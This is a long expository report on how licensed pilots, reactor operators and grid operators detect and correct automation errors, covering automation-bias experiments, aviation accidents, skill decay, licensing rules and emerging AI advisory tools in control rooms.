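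The command lasted less than two seconds, but it threw almost everyone without a seat belt against the ceiling, according to FlightGlobal. The autopilot had disconnected, so the captain was already flying by hand. He pulled back on his sidestick and levelled off. Nearly three minutes later the computers pitched the aircraft down again, less severely. The crew declared an emergency at 12:54 and landed at Learmonth at 13:50, according to Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Airbus A330-303 VH-QPA, Tuesday 7 October 2008*.

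The pilots did well, but they could not have stopped the first dive, and they could not prevent the second even though they knew about the first. Their skill mattered most during the following hour, when they had to land an aircraft they no longer trusted. Airbus addressed the cause by redesigning how its computers processed the sensor data.

Qantas flight 32 is a clearer case of people correcting a machine's advice. On 4 November 2010 an engine on the Airbus A380 burst a few minutes after take-off from Singapore, with 469 people on board. Fragments cut through wiring, hydraulic lines and fuel tanks. The aircraft could still fly, so the crew circled and worked through the checklists the computer displayed for about 50 minutes.

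The computer prompted the pilots to move fuel between tanks to balance the aircraft. They decided against it because fuel was leaking from a wing and they did not know which parts of the system still worked. A program for calculating landing distance then gave no usable answer. The runway was dry, so the pilots removed allowances for a wet one and found that they could stop with about 100 metres to spare. They landed after nearly two hours in the air, and nobody was hurt.

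This was an unusually favourable test. The crew had time, a flyable aircraft and five experienced pilots in the cockpit, because two extra captains were there for a routine check. The failure, an engine explosion, was also impossible to overlook. FirstEnergy's operators had a similar amount of time but no equally obvious sign of a problem.

### Experiments on automation bias

Experiments can show how often people follow bad advice because researchers can count the chances people had to do so, which nobody can do for accidents. Mosier, Skitka, Heers and Burdick (1998), in *Automation Bias*, put 25 airline pilots in a flight simulator and made the automation fail in ways that the pilots could have spotted on other displays. In one failure, the automation did not carry out an altitude change correctly. The pilots missed about 55 per cent of the failures.

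The experimenters also showed a false engine fire message while the other engine indications stayed normal. Every pilot who received it shut down the engine, and about two-thirds later remembered seeing at least one other sign of fire that had not been there. Shutting down one engine may be a sensible precaution against an uncontrolled fire. The false memories are more worrying, because a pilot who remembers a confirmation that never happened will not learn to check more carefully next time.

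In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave 80 students a simpler task, tracking a target while watching gauges. Half had a computer that alerted them when a gauge needed attention. The students knew the gauges were always right, but the computer occasionally made mistakes.

| Type of event | Without the computer | With the computer |
|---|---|---|
| The computer failed to flag a problem | 3% missed it | 41% missed it |
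| The computer recommended the wrong action | does not apply | 65% followed it |

These figures cover only events that the computer got wrong, so they do not show that it did harm overall. The students also had far less training than a reactor operator, but the professional pilots in the earlier study made the same two kinds of error.

The rules for licensed operators usually require more than one qualified person, but Skitka and colleagues (2000) found that two-person teams missed as many problems and followed as much bad advice from a computer as people working alone. Warning participants about automation bias made them less likely to follow bad advice, but no better at noticing problems the computer had failed to flag, the kind that FirstEnergy's operators missed.

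The study of pilots also tested accountability. Telling pilots they would have to justify their performance made no significant difference, but those who said they felt personally accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. The feeling may not have caused the checking, since careful people may simply feel more responsible. If it did, a licence would help to the extent that it fosters this feeling, and the threat of losing the licence might add little.

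Recent experiments with AI advice have more often tested doctors than control-room operators. Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases, along with diagnostic advice from a chatbot. All the doctors had taken a 20-hour course on using AI. Those who received only correct advice scored about 85 per cent, while those whose advice contained deliberate errors in three cases scored about 73 per cent. The doctors could ignore the chatbot, so their training and qualifications protected them only partly from its errors. Written cases are a poor approximation of control-room work, but the results match those of the older cockpit studies.

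### Saves that leave little trace

Accident reports make crews look worse than they are because the reports mostly leave out successes. If crews deal with 990 of 1,000 serious faults, investigators will write ten reports, all about crews that failed.

The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew flew the same aircraft with the same fault. According to the NTSB, MCAS pushed the nose down several times before the pilots realised that the tail was moving by itself. The captain turned off the motor moving it, turned it back on, saw the problem return almost at once, and turned it off again. The crew adjusted the tail by hand for the rest of the flight. After landing, the captain told an engineer about the disagreeing speed and altitude readings and a warning light, and the aircraft took off again the next morning. Indonesian investigators later criticised the captain for not reporting the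 shaking control column or the steps that had saved the flight.

That flight is well known only because of the crash that followed. It suggests that a crew could handle the fault, though this crew had help from a third pilot riding in the cockpit. It also shows that the danger can remain after a successful rescue if nobody fully reports the fault.

The BEA examined 13 other cases in which Airbus A330s and A340s lost reliable speed readings at cruising altitude, which provide a rough comparison for the Air France 447 crash. All 13 aircraft stayed within their safe limits, so an assessment based on the crash alone would be far too pessimistic about how crews handle this failure.

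But the investigators found no sign that any of the 13 crews had carried out the memorised actions for unreliable speed, and four crews never identified the failure. The crews mostly held the aircraft steady or descended until the readings returned. Their restraint helped, but the fault was also usually short, and the aircraft stayed fairly stable without much input.

The broadest evidence comes from observers who ride in the cockpit on ordinary flights. *Operational Use of Flight Path Management Systems* (2013), by a joint FAA and industry working group, drew on about 9,000 such flights. Pilots dealt with an aircraft malfunction on about 20 per cent of them. The working group concluded that pilots often reduce risks and that the aviation system relies on them to do so.

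Holbrook and colleagues (2019), at NASA, used that figure to estimate how often pilots succeed. Airlines worldwide made about 244 million jet flights from 2007 to 2016 and had 388 accidents. If human error contributed to 80 per cent of the accidents, that is about 310. If pilots handled a malfunction on 20 per cent of the flights, that is about 49 million, or

0.20 × 244,000,000 / (0.80 × 388) ≈ 157,000

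successes for every accident involving human error.

The ratio is a useful corrective, but it greatly overstates how many disasters pilots prevent. Most malfunctions are minor, and many would not have caused an accident even if the crew had ignored them. The ratio also covers all kinds of equipment, so it does not show how often pilots catch automation errors. A better measure would count only the flights that would otherwise have crashed, but nobody can directly observe which flights those are.

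Automation also corrects pilots' errors, usually without an official investigation. Automatic protections stop pilots from stalling an aircraft, and ground-proximity warnings prompt them to turn away from mountains. A comparison of pilots and automation would be misleading if it left out these cases, just as it would be if it counted only the pilots' recorded failures. There seems to be no public observation data on this scale for reactor and grid operators, so the case for them depends more on evidence from accidents and simulators.

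### When a licensed person helps

The accidents differ mainly in how much time the crew had and whether they used evidence that the fault had not corrupted.

| Case | Time to act | Evidence unaffected by the fault | Did the crew use it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | More than 2 hours | Falling pressure, hot drain pipe, water in the building | Too late |
| 2003 blackout | Nearly 2 hours | Phone calls, raw measurements | Too late |
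| Air France 447 | 46 seconds before the continuous stall warning | Pitch and engine power | No |
| Lion Air 610 | About 8 minutes | First officer's instruments, movement of the trim wheel | Partly |
| Iberian blackout | About 90 seconds | Voltage readings | No time |
| Qantas 72 | None before the first dive, then about an hour | The other data units, the view outside | Yes, to recover and land |
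| Qantas 32 | Nearly 2 hours | Sight of the damaged wing, the way the aircraft handled | Yes |

When only seconds are available, a licensed person can help if the correct first response is simple and well practised, such as holding an aircraft's nose steady. Otherwise the protection has to be automatic. Designers should not count on a quick human response unless ordinary crews have managed it in a realistic simulator with all the accompanying alarms.

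With minutes or hours, people can do things that the automation cannot, as the crew of Qantas 32 did when they refused to move the fuel. But time alone is not enough. The operators at Three Mile Island and in Ohio also needed something to make them doubt their first explanation, such as a colleague new to the problem or a routine check against an independent instrument. A regulator could require both, which would probably help more than another hour of classroom training on automation bias.

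The source of an operator's information is especially important when AI tools enter the control room. A program that sorted through 100 alarms and displayed the three that mattered would have been very useful at Three Mile Island. But if operators came to rely on it and it missed an important alarm without warning, they would be as uninformed as FirstEnergy's operators were, even if nobody had falsified the display. Operators can catch such a tool's errors only if the original readings stay visible and somebody is assigned to check them.

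## Do operators keep the skill to take over?

Checking a tool against the original readings takes skill, and Bainbridge predicted that operators would lose that skill once machines did the work. A licence shows that its holder was competent on the day of the exam, but how long that competence lasts depends on the kind of skill and on what the operator does between exams.

### What airline pilots forget

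In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a NASA simulator. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flight hours. They flew arrivals, approaches and abandoned landings with different amounts of automation, while a second pilot carried out their orders but gave no advice.

The 16 pilots in the study retained their hand-flying skills fairly well. Only two said they ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director off, yet during arrivals and approaches the group did not perform significantly worse with both off than with the autopilot on. With so few pilots, though, the study could have missed a modest decline.

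Navigation was much worse. The researchers took away the flight management computer, which tracks the aircraft along its route, and had the pilots navigate by radio beacons. All of them had learned this in their early training, but none had practised it recently. Only one pilot finished without a significant error. Seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing, six then flew the wrong heading, and three descended below the minimum altitude. They had lost track of where they were in the procedure and what came next, though nearly all could still tune a beacon and fly to it.

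Casner and colleagues also turned off the system that alerts pilots to instrument failures, and then made instruments fail.

| Fault | Said something was wrong | Checked other instruments | Identified the fault | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lagged | 16 of 16 | 11 | 13 | 12 strayed from their altitude |
| Heading indicator was off | 15 | 10 | 9 | 6 strayed from their heading |
| All speed readings were wrong | 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 set off the stall warning |

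The last fault resembles the one on Air France 447, except that no speed reading came back. Half the pilots had at most two stall warnings before they resolved the problem, and the rest had between four and 13.

These results fit an older experiment that Casner and colleagues describe, in which pilots stopped flying for four months. They kept their hand-eye skills but lost much of their ability to recall procedures and recognise abnormal situations. The 747 study had no earlier test of the same pilots, so it cannot show how much of their weakness automation caused. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). Following the automation closely may preserve skill, or attentive people may just be better pilots.

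Haslbeck and Hoermann got less reassuring results on hand-flying in a larger study, *Flying the Needles* (2016), in which 126 randomly selected airline pilots flew an approach by hand. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month and use the automation heavily, flew less accurately than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total experience did. These results are compatible with those of Casner and colleagues, because a pilot can fly less precisely without making the large errors they counted.

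Pilots can also forget how the automation works. *Cognitive Skill Degradation* (Lubold, Finseth and colleagues, 2024), a study for the FAA, compared 24 pilots in Airbus A320 and Boeing 737 simulators. Eight were current, eight had last flown 6 to 12 months earlier, and eight had last flown 12 to 24 months earlier. All of them flew a stable approach into Los Angeles, but some of those who had been away struggled to remember how the autopilot's modes interact with the flight management computer, or where to find information in that computer. When 11 of the pilots returned five months later, two forgot to arm the autopilot's approach mode and one had to abandon the landing because the aircraft was not set up properly.

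Half of the 24 pilots had trouble programming or checking a holding pattern, and the current pilots did no better at this than the others. A rule that requires only recent flying would not detect this weakness.

### Why employers may let skills decline

Evidence on whether learned AI erodes skill comes mainly from medicine. In one study, after clinics introduced an AI aid for colonoscopies, their doctors' detection rate for precancerous growths in procedures without AI fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), critics doubt that this was a loss of skill because the study covered only 19 doctors, the patients seen before and after the change differed, and other measures of detection did not decline significantly.

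*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) argues that an employer could let skills decline even if it foresees the consequences. In the paper's model, an employer chooses how much practice to pay for, and an automated checker helps its staff find errors. A better checker reduces the benefit of extra human skill while the checker is working.

| Share of errors detected in the model | Least informative checker | Most informative checker |
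|---|---|---|
| While the checker works | 86.8% | 99.3% |
| When it first fails | 75.0% | 21.5% |

With the best checker, the organisation stops routine practice altogether. These figures come from a numerical illustration of how the incentive works, not a forecast of what would happen in a control room. The gap also shrinks to 6 percentage points within ten periods, because the organisation starts retraining as soon as the checker fails. But at a reactor or in a cockpit, an emergency could be over long before retraining helped.

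The staff therefore need spare skill in advance. If they lose 10 per cent of it each period and new training takes four periods to have an effect, their existing skill has to survive three rounds of loss. To stay at a required level of 1, they must start at

1 / 0.9³ ≈ 1.37,

or about 37 per cent above the minimum. An employer trying to keep costs down may not pay for that margin, which is a good reason for regulators to require practice.

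### What pilots have to practise

An airline pilot must have made at least three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft in the past 90 days. This rule maintains skills that pilots use on every flight, but a pilot can comply while leaving nearly everything between take-off and landing to the autopilot. Pilots may generally switch it on at 500 feet after take-off, or lower with FAA approval.

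Airline pilots' periodic simulator training and checks cover emergencies. The standard rules require training or a check about every six months for captains and about every year for first officers, although many airlines follow an approved alternative schedule. The checks do not always test hand-flying. An examiner told the Transportation Department's internal auditor that most pilots "turn on the autopilot as soon as they can" during graded events, to reduce the chance of a mistake.

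*Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016), an audit by the DOT Office of Inspector General, found that the FAA did not know how often airline pilots flew by hand. FAA officials estimated that automation was in use 90 per cent of the time, but had no industry-wide data to confirm it. In 2013 the agency had encouraged airlines to let pilots fly manually more often, but had not checked whether they did. Of the nine airlines the auditors visited, only two analysed their own data on autopilot use. Two discouraged manual flying in normal conditions, and one of these allowed it only in "low-threat" environments, where its managers said its pilots rarely or never flew.

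Pilots' own ratings are a poor measure of their flying skills. In *Diminishing Skills?*, Gillen (2010) had 30 airline pilots fly five basic manoeuvres on instruments without automation. The pilots believed they were still highly skilled, but according to the DOT Office of Inspector General, their average scores ranged from 2.4 to 3.2 on a five-point scale, on which 4 corresponded to the FAA standard.

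The FAA replied to the auditors that it had always required training and testing in manual flying, and that a new rule would strengthen these requirements. Since 2019, airlines have had to train pilots to fly arrivals and departures manually, recover from a full stall, and handle the loss of reliable speed readings, among other things. These tasks are much closer to a real takeover than three ordinary landings. The auditors objected that the FAA had not explained how it knew the extra training would be enough.

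Manual flying practice on ordinary flights is still mostly up to the airline. FAA guidance from 2022 supports extensive manual flying in normal operations, but it is not binding. EASA's *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), which is also voluntary, encourages practice and says that constant use of automation does not maintain manual skills. EASA is more cautious than the FAA about practising with passengers on board, and wants airlines to assess the conditions carefully first. European airlines' policies range from requiring full automation whenever possible to encouraging pilots to switch it off.

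Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) reports on a survey of 23 airlines, in which 30 per cent admitted knowing little about how well their pilots fly manually. Some respondents said pilots avoided hand-flying because the airline's flight data monitoring would show small deviations. Regulators could use this data to see how much pilots practise, but the monitoring may therefore discourage practice unless airlines promise not to penalise minor deviations.

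### Reactor operators and the five manipulations

To keep an active licence, a reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each calendar quarter. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours of supervised shift work before resuming. But under the eCFR definition, "actively performing the functions" means only holding a licensed position on the crew and carrying out its duties. At a plant running steadily at full power, an operator can work all the required shifts without changing the reactor's power by hand.

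Section 55.31(a)(5) requires applicants for a first licence to perform at least five significant control manipulations that affect reactivity or power, either on the plant or on a simulator modelled on it. On a simulator, they can choose from ordinary operations, such as start-ups and large power changes, and faults, such as a mispositioned control rod. An applicant could therefore meet the requirement with routine operations alone. Operators do not have to repeat the five manipulations to stay licensed.

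Retraining does more to preserve the skills operators need to take over. The standard programme for reactor operators has them practise some faults every year, including loss of coolant and loss of electrical power, and others, such as failures of automatic controls, every two years. Southern Nuclear (2021), which runs plants in Georgia and Alabama, describes a week of classroom and simulator training every five weeks. Of the three professions, reactor operators have by far the strongest requirements for practising rare events.

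The newer reactor rules are looser. Part 53 sets no fixed number of manipulations, and the Part 57 proposal for microreactors accepts that very long periods may pass between manual manipulations. This is reasonable if the reactor is safe without an operator, but an operator who has to intervene may never have done so on a real reactor. For generally licensed operators, the plant owner must keep the exams, the answers and records of any remedial training, so NRC inspectors can at least check what the owner tested.

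### Hours of training on the grid

Grid operators keep their credentials by completing training hours and do not have to work a minimum number of shifts. NERC's programme has traditionally required at least 30 hours of simulations in each three-year period. Table-top exercises have counted towards this total, so an operator may spend some of those hours talking through an emergency instead of handling one on a realistic display.

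The number of hours does not show what an operator can do. Fallon (2026), in *Operator Training and Human Factors in the EIOC*, reports that researchers at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory are working on better measures. Operators from four utilities have trained in the laboratory's simulated control room, where a trainer rated how well they understood the state of the grid. A planned 12-hour course in critical thinking would also record which screens operators open after a fault, such as the loss of a generator, and compare their steps with an ideal sequence.

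The researchers would calculate

content accuracy = *TP* / (*TP* + *FP* + *FN*),

where *TP* is the number of correct steps taken, *FP* the number of unnecessary steps and *FN* the number of missing steps. Suppose the ideal response has five steps, and an operator takes four of them plus one unnecessary one. The score is 4 / (4 + 1 + 1), or about 67 per cent. A separate score covers the order of the steps. These measures would say more about readiness than a training certificate does, though they could penalise an operator who solved the problem in an unexpected way.

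### Can simulators replace experience?

Defenders of licensing can reply that daily work was never a good way to learn about rare events. Suppose a fault occurs once every ten years at a reactor with five crews. Each crew would face it about once in 50 years, so an operator would probably never see it in a full career there. A crew that practises the fault in a simulator every two years would face it 25 times as often. Simulators also let operators make mistakes safely and repeat the exercise until they get it right.

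Some evidence suggests that simulators can help people learn and keep skills. Gan and Gan cite medical research in which simulation combined with deliberate practice taught specific skills better than traditional clinical training did. Casner and colleagues point to good evidence that even computer-based simulators can help maintain skills such as navigation and diagnosing faults. A full control-room simulator is expensive and often busy, so cheaper equipment could allow more frequent practice. In *Acquisition of Operator Skills Through Part-scope Simulator Training*, Pakarinen, Laarni and colleagues interviewed trainee reactor operators, who valued simulators of only part of a plant for this reason.

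It is less clear whether the skills carry over to an unexpected fault. The DOT Office of Inspector General describes a 2013 NASA study in which pilots faced abnormal events both in the predictable form common in airline training and in a less predictable form. The study concluded that the responses pilots learn in training may not transfer well to real flights. In the 747 experiment, the seven pilots who said they at least sometimes practised puzzling instrument readings in recurrent training did no better on any of the three faults than the other nine, though the groups were too small to rule out a moderate benefit. Casner and colleagues suspect that airlines rehearse a few familiar failures and neglect the general skill of working out what is wrong.

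A simulator can also behave differently from the plant. The NRC inspects a simulator before accepting it for exams and control manipulations, according to the NRC's *FAQs for New Reactor Operator Licensing*. Part 55 allows the simulator to be compared with either actual or predicted plant behaviour. A new design with no operating history has only predictions, so if the designers misunderstand the reactor, the same error could appear in both the safety analysis and the operators' training.

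Regulators could make simulator tests more like a real takeover without requiring more hours. Examiners could turn off the alerts, as Casner and colleagues did, and introduce an unrehearsed fault at an unexpected time. The FAA and the NRC already have examiners and simulators for this, but NERC would have to add a practical test to its certification.

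## How much operators still decide as AI enters control rooms and cockpits

The skills operators need to keep depend on which decisions they still make. In all three fields, conventional automation took over the fastest decisions long ago. Newer AI tools mostly help with slower ones, such as which alarm to deal with first or whether a power line can go out of service tomorrow.

### The grid's layers of automation

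Several automatic systems control the grid at once, each at its own speed.

| Timescale | System | What it does | The operator's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under a second | Protective relays and remedial action schemes | Disconnect faulty lines, generators or customers | None at the time |
| A few seconds | Automatic generation control | Raises or lowers the output of selected power stations | Watches, and can suspend it |
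| About five minutes | Market dispatch software | Finds the cheapest safe output for every power station | Approves the result or adjusts the inputs |
| Hours to days | Scheduling and outage planning tools | Help plan which power stations run and which lines are out for repair | Decides |

A protective relay measures current and voltage and opens a circuit breaker when it detects a fault, typically within about a tenth of a second. A remedial action scheme responds automatically to wider problems. For example, when a major line fails, the scheme may immediately disconnect a power station so that its output doesn't overload the remaining lines. Engineers choose the triggers in advance, and operators can switch some schemes on or off, but nobody approves individual actions.

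Automatic generation control keeps supply and demand in balance across an area. Every few seconds it calculates the area control error, which, leaving out corrections for metering, is

*ACE* = (*E* − *E*ₛ) + *β*(*f* − 60).

Here *E* is the power the area is exporting, *E*ₛ is the export it scheduled, *f* is the grid's frequency in hertz, and *β* is the support, in megawatts, that the area is expected to give neighbouring areas for each hertz the frequency deviates from 60. Suppose an area exports 1,000 megawatts when it had scheduled 1,050, the frequency is 59.98 hertz, and *β* is 2,000 megawatts per hertz. The error is −50 − 40 = −90 megawatts, so the program raises the output of participating power stations by about 90 megawatts. This is closed-loop control, and an operator normally intervenes only if the system malfunctions.

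In market dispatch, by contrast, a person is formally part of each cycle. The software chooses each power station's output to minimise total cost while meeting demand and keeping every line within its limits. Suppose demand is 400 megawatts, and two 300-megawatt power stations charge $20 and $50 per megawatt-hour. The cheapest option is to take 300 megawatts from the first and 100 from the second. If the line from the first can carry only 250, the software has to move 50 megawatts to the second, which costs an extra $1,500 an hour.

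Anyone can check that answer, but PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 eastern states and Washington, D.C., has more than a thousand generators. *Five Minute Dispatch and Pricing* (2019), by PJM's independent market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, describes how the program takes a snapshot of the grid and solves the problem for a time a few minutes ahead, after which an operator approves the solution. The operator can judge whether the solution looks reasonable but cannot rework it by hand, which is close to the task that Bainbridge called impossible.

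The criteria for approving dispatch solutions have not always been clear. A generation shortfall in PJM's area in July 2018 led to a review of how PJM described its procedures. PJM's *Five minute dispatch and pricing* (2019), a problem statement that followed, raised questions about who approved the solutions and what criteria they used. Without clear criteria, operators can refuse a solution but have little guidance on when to do so.

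Operators have more to decide when conditions are abnormal. *High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms* (Cassiadoro, Kincic and colleagues, 2021) lists grid operators' tasks, which include responding when a line exceeds its limit, managing energy shortages and restoring power after a blackout. Several of these may come up at once, and the operator has to decide which to do first.

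The division of work between operators and automation is still changing. In December 2024, PJM switched from calling on its emergency reserves by phone to using electronic messages and automatic generation control. According to Monitoring Analytics' *Market Monitoring Report* (2026), the 26 disturbances between July 2024 and March 2026 lasted 3.4 minutes on average, 43 per cent less than in the previous period, and none lasted five minutes. The figures include a few months before the switch, so the switch may not explain the whole improvement. Still, this looks like a sensible use of automation, because decisions are carried out faster without a change in who makes them.

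Data centres, including those that run AI, are creating problems on the grid too quickly for operators to respond. NERC issued its highest level of alert about them in May 2026, according to the *CMEP Monthly Update Letter May 2026* (2026) from ReliabilityFirst, one of NERC's regional bodies. Large computing sites had suddenly cut their demand or made the grid oscillate within seconds, which left little or no time for anyone to respond. NERC told grid companies to take seven actions, including on modelling, protection and control. For events like these, people make the important decisions before the data centre connects to the grid.

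### AI tools for grid operators

NERC published a white paper in November 2024 on the benefits and risks of using AI to assist operators in real-time operations. The paper is not a standard, so NERC cannot fine a company for ignoring it.

Regulators seem to have added few binding rules on the subject since then. NERC's cybersecurity standards "say nothing at all either for or against" AI, according to a February 2026 commentary in Energy Central. In July, FERC staff held a conference on grid software, which gathered views but made no rules. New York audited its utilities' use of AI and identified a risk in their "growing dependency" on it, according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*.

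Grid companies and laboratories have moved faster. In *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, proposes machine-learning systems that would give operators recommendations "during critical moments". Larson (2026) reports in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* that the Energy Department's Genesis Mission is also funding tools to support operators in real time.

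One of the most ambitious research projects is eGridGPT, from the National Laboratory of the Rockies (formerly the National Renewable Energy Laboratory). It combines a large language model with a digital twin, a simulation of the grid that uses live measurements. Kroposki's *Generative AI for Grid Operations* describes eGridGPT's alarm tool, which reads alarms and operating instructions, uses simulation programs, and explains what may be going wrong.

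In Kroposki's example, many substations have lost their lines and frequency is falling. The tool displays three yes-or-no prompts: whether to restart a data link, rerun the power flow calculation, and redispatch generation. It also warns of a possible energy emergency and brings up the relevant NERC procedure. The first two prompts concern information, but answering yes to the third could change the output of many power stations.

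The developers want a person to approve such steps. A slide in Choi, Jain and Zhang (2024), in *Digital Twin + AI*, reads "Final Decision Belongs to Operator, Not AI", and another reserves decision-making for NERC-certified operators. The simulation is supposed to make approval meaningful by showing the operator an action's likely effect beforehand. But if the digital twin and the recommendation rely on the same wrong measurement, the simulation could make bad advice look safe.

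*Control Room of the Future* (Choi, 2026) lists obstacles to using eGridGPT in practice. The model produces probabilistic output for a grid governed by physical laws. Confidentiality agreements restrict the data available for training, and the model may perform badly in extreme conditions it has never encountered. This last weakness matters most in emergencies, when operators most need help.

### A deployed tool in California

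The California ISO (CAISO), which runs most of California's grid and oversees reliability across much of the West, already uses an AI tool called Genie to review planned outages. Khuhro's *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, the maker's account of the tool, reports that CAISO receives more than 500 new generator outage requests and 200 transmission requests a day, and that reviewing them takes about 40 hours of staff time.

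Genie reads the requests, the results of modelling and market checks, and records of earlier outages. Each night it examines more than 500 requests for the next day in under eight minutes and flags anything unusual. It also answers questions about operating procedures, with citations, and monitors critical outages as conditions change. Staff can see the evidence behind each recommendation, and they make the final decision.

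Genie is therefore advisory, and its users have time to check its advice. Someone reviewing tomorrow's outages can ask a colleague or run another study, which an operator facing a cascade can't do. Even so, taking the wrong line out of service could leave the grid vulnerable the next day.

However, 40 hours for 700 requests is only about three and a half minutes each. Once Genie has flagged the unusual requests, it would be natural for reviewers to spend most of their time on those and skim the rest. They would then still catch many false alarms but miss more of the problems that Genie missed.

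CAISO's first measure of success during the pilot was whether Genie reduced the time operators spent reviewing outages, according to Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot*. This measure is reasonable, but a team can save time by checking less as well as by checking better, so CAISO would also need to measure missed problems. When someone asked Khuhro's panel how to test for missed problems, the panel answered in part that people provide a second line of defence, which is true only if they review some requests without relying on the flags.

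### AI at nuclear plants

At operating nuclear plants, AI mostly helps with paperwork. Diablo Canyon in California began installing a generative AI system from Atomic Canyon in 2024 to search the plant's technical documents and regulatory records. The plant's owner, PG&E, estimated that staff spent about 15,000 hours a year on these searches. Other plants use machine learning to sort workers' reports of faults and near misses, and neither kind of tool can move control rods.

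AI tools that search documents and sort fault reports can influence safety decisions. If a search misses the latest version of a procedure, an engineer may give the control room outdated advice, and if software marks a fault report as minor, a manager may never read it. But staff usually have time to check the original document, so these tools are much easier to supervise than ones that give advice during an accident.

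The NRC's 2023 strategic plan for AI sets out a provisional scale of autonomy. The examples here are illustrations and not the NRC's own.

| NRC level | Who makes the decision | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Insight | A person, with help from the machine | Searching documents |
| 2. Collaboration | A person, who checks recommendations that could affect safety or control | Recommending a change in reactor power |
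| 3. Operation | The machine, under human supervision | Changing power while an operator watches |
| 4. Fully autonomous | The machine, without human intervention | Running the reactor unattended |

The legal boundary between levels 2 and 3 is clear, because someone has to approve the action at level 2, but it may be hard to see in practice. An operator at level 2 who approves every recommendation within a few seconds has less influence than an attentive operator at level 3 who occasionally intervenes. To know which level a plant has reached in practice, an inspector would have to observe what operators do before they approve.

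Researchers have tested closed-loop control on small reactors for decades. In the 1980s, John Bernard and colleagues at MIT let a computer change the power of the university's research reactor. A supervisory program overrode the controller if reversing the control rod would no longer stop the power rise at the target level. A separate protection system could also shut the reactor down. The software followed written rules, so the tests show that automatic control is possible but not that a learned controller would be safe.

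More recently, Idaho National Laboratory and Idaho State University connected a digital twin to a 5-watt teaching reactor. The twin used machine learning to predict the reactor's behaviour and compared the predictions with live measurements, but it did not control the reactor. No learned model is known to move the control rods of an operating US power reactor. Developers are planning remote and autonomous commercial reactors, but most of these plans depend on reactors that would be safe without an operator.

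### Autopilots and emergency landings

FAA officials estimate that automation flies airliners about 90 per cent of the time. The autopilot is closed-loop, but it follows targets the pilots set, such as a heading, an altitude or a programmed route. The pilots decide whether to go around a storm, divert to another airport or abandon an approach. Many airliners can land automatically at suitably equipped airports, after the crew has chosen the runway and set up the approach.

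Emergency systems take over some of those choices. If an Airbus A350 loses cabin pressure and the crew doesn't respond, it can begin an emergency descent by itself after a short countdown. Garmin's Autoland, which the FAA first approved in 2020 for a small private aircraft, goes further and lands the aircraft. A passenger can start it with a button, or it can start itself if the pilot seems incapacitated. It picks an airport based on factors such as weather, fuel and runway length, broadcasts its plan by radio, and stops the aircraft on the runway after landing. A pilot can disconnect it at any time.

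Autoland was first used in a real emergency on 20 December 2025, when a Beechcraft King Air with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure after leaving Aspen, Colorado. The system switched itself on, broadcast a radio message that the pilot was incapacitated, and landed the aircraft at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver.

Both pilots were conscious and wearing oxygen masks. The aircraft's operator, Buffalo River Aviation, said the pilots had chosen to leave Autoland on because they faced cloud, ice, mountains and an unexplained loss of pressure. It cited their emergency authority under 14 CFR 91.3. It also said they could not have kept some of Autoland's functions and taken over the rest.

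The pilots therefore chose not to interfere. That was probably wise, and they could have reversed the decision while the aircraft was in the air. A less prepared crew might have left the system on out of confusion, and the flight would have looked the same from the ground. Autoland runs on conventional software, not learned AI.

### European and American plans for AI in aviation

EASA divides AI systems into three levels. At level 1 the system assists a person. At level 2 the person and the system work as a team, and the system may carry out some decisions under human supervision. Level 3 covers advanced automation, with little or no supervision.

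In November 2025 EASA proposed its first detailed requirements for trustworthy AI in aviation, covering levels 1 and 2. They include requirements on training data quality, assurance that a model has learned what it should, explanations for users, and the division of work between people and machines. EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply the requirements to particular areas of aviation. EASA has kept a supervising person in the framework for now by starting with levels 1 and 2, and has postponed the harder question of how to approve AI that works without one.

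The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety emphasises the difference between "learned" AI, whose behaviour is fixed after training, and "learning" AI, which keeps changing in use. This matters for licensing because a pilot can discover some of a fixed system's weaknesses by practising with it. If the system later changes, part of that knowledge may be out of date. The roadmap also warns against treating AI as if it were a person, because responsibility has to stay with the people who design and use it. The roadmap is a plan, so it sets no binding requirements.

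### From advice to decision

These systems cover the whole range from advisory to closed-loop.

| System | Position on the scale | What the person can do |
|---|---|---|
| Diablo Canyon's document search | Supplies information | Check the original document |
| Genie and eGridGPT | Advisory | Accept or reject the advice |
| Market dispatch | Advisory in form, with routine approval | Refuse a solution or adjust the inputs |
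| Automatic generation control | Closed-loop | Suspend it |
| Airliner autopilot | Closed-loop, with targets set by pilots | Change the targets or disconnect it |
| Garmin Autoland | Closed-loop, including the choice of airport | Disconnect it |
| Protective relays | Closed-loop | Nothing in time |

A system can move down this table in practice without any change to the software or the rules, for example through filtering. Kroposki gives the example of 1,000 alarms an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds, which nobody could investigate individually. If a tool displays the 20 most important, the operator makes a real choice among those 20, but the tool has already set aside the other 980. The operator can't reject that filtering without knowing what those alarms were.

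*View from the TOP Webinar Series 2026* (2026), from EPRI, the US electricity industry's research institute, describes aLLarMa, an assistant that lets operators ask questions about alarms in plain English. It is starting to go beyond filtering alarms, and its 2026 version adds basic suggested actions. The tool also has an expert mode with shorter explanations and less context. Experts may well prefer this, but it gives them less information to help them notice a mistake.

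EPRI keeps the grid data separate from the language model and says this eliminates hallucinations, meaning invented answers. Separation can stop the model from inventing a measurement, but it is less clear whether it can prevent the model from misreading a correct one or suggesting the wrong response.

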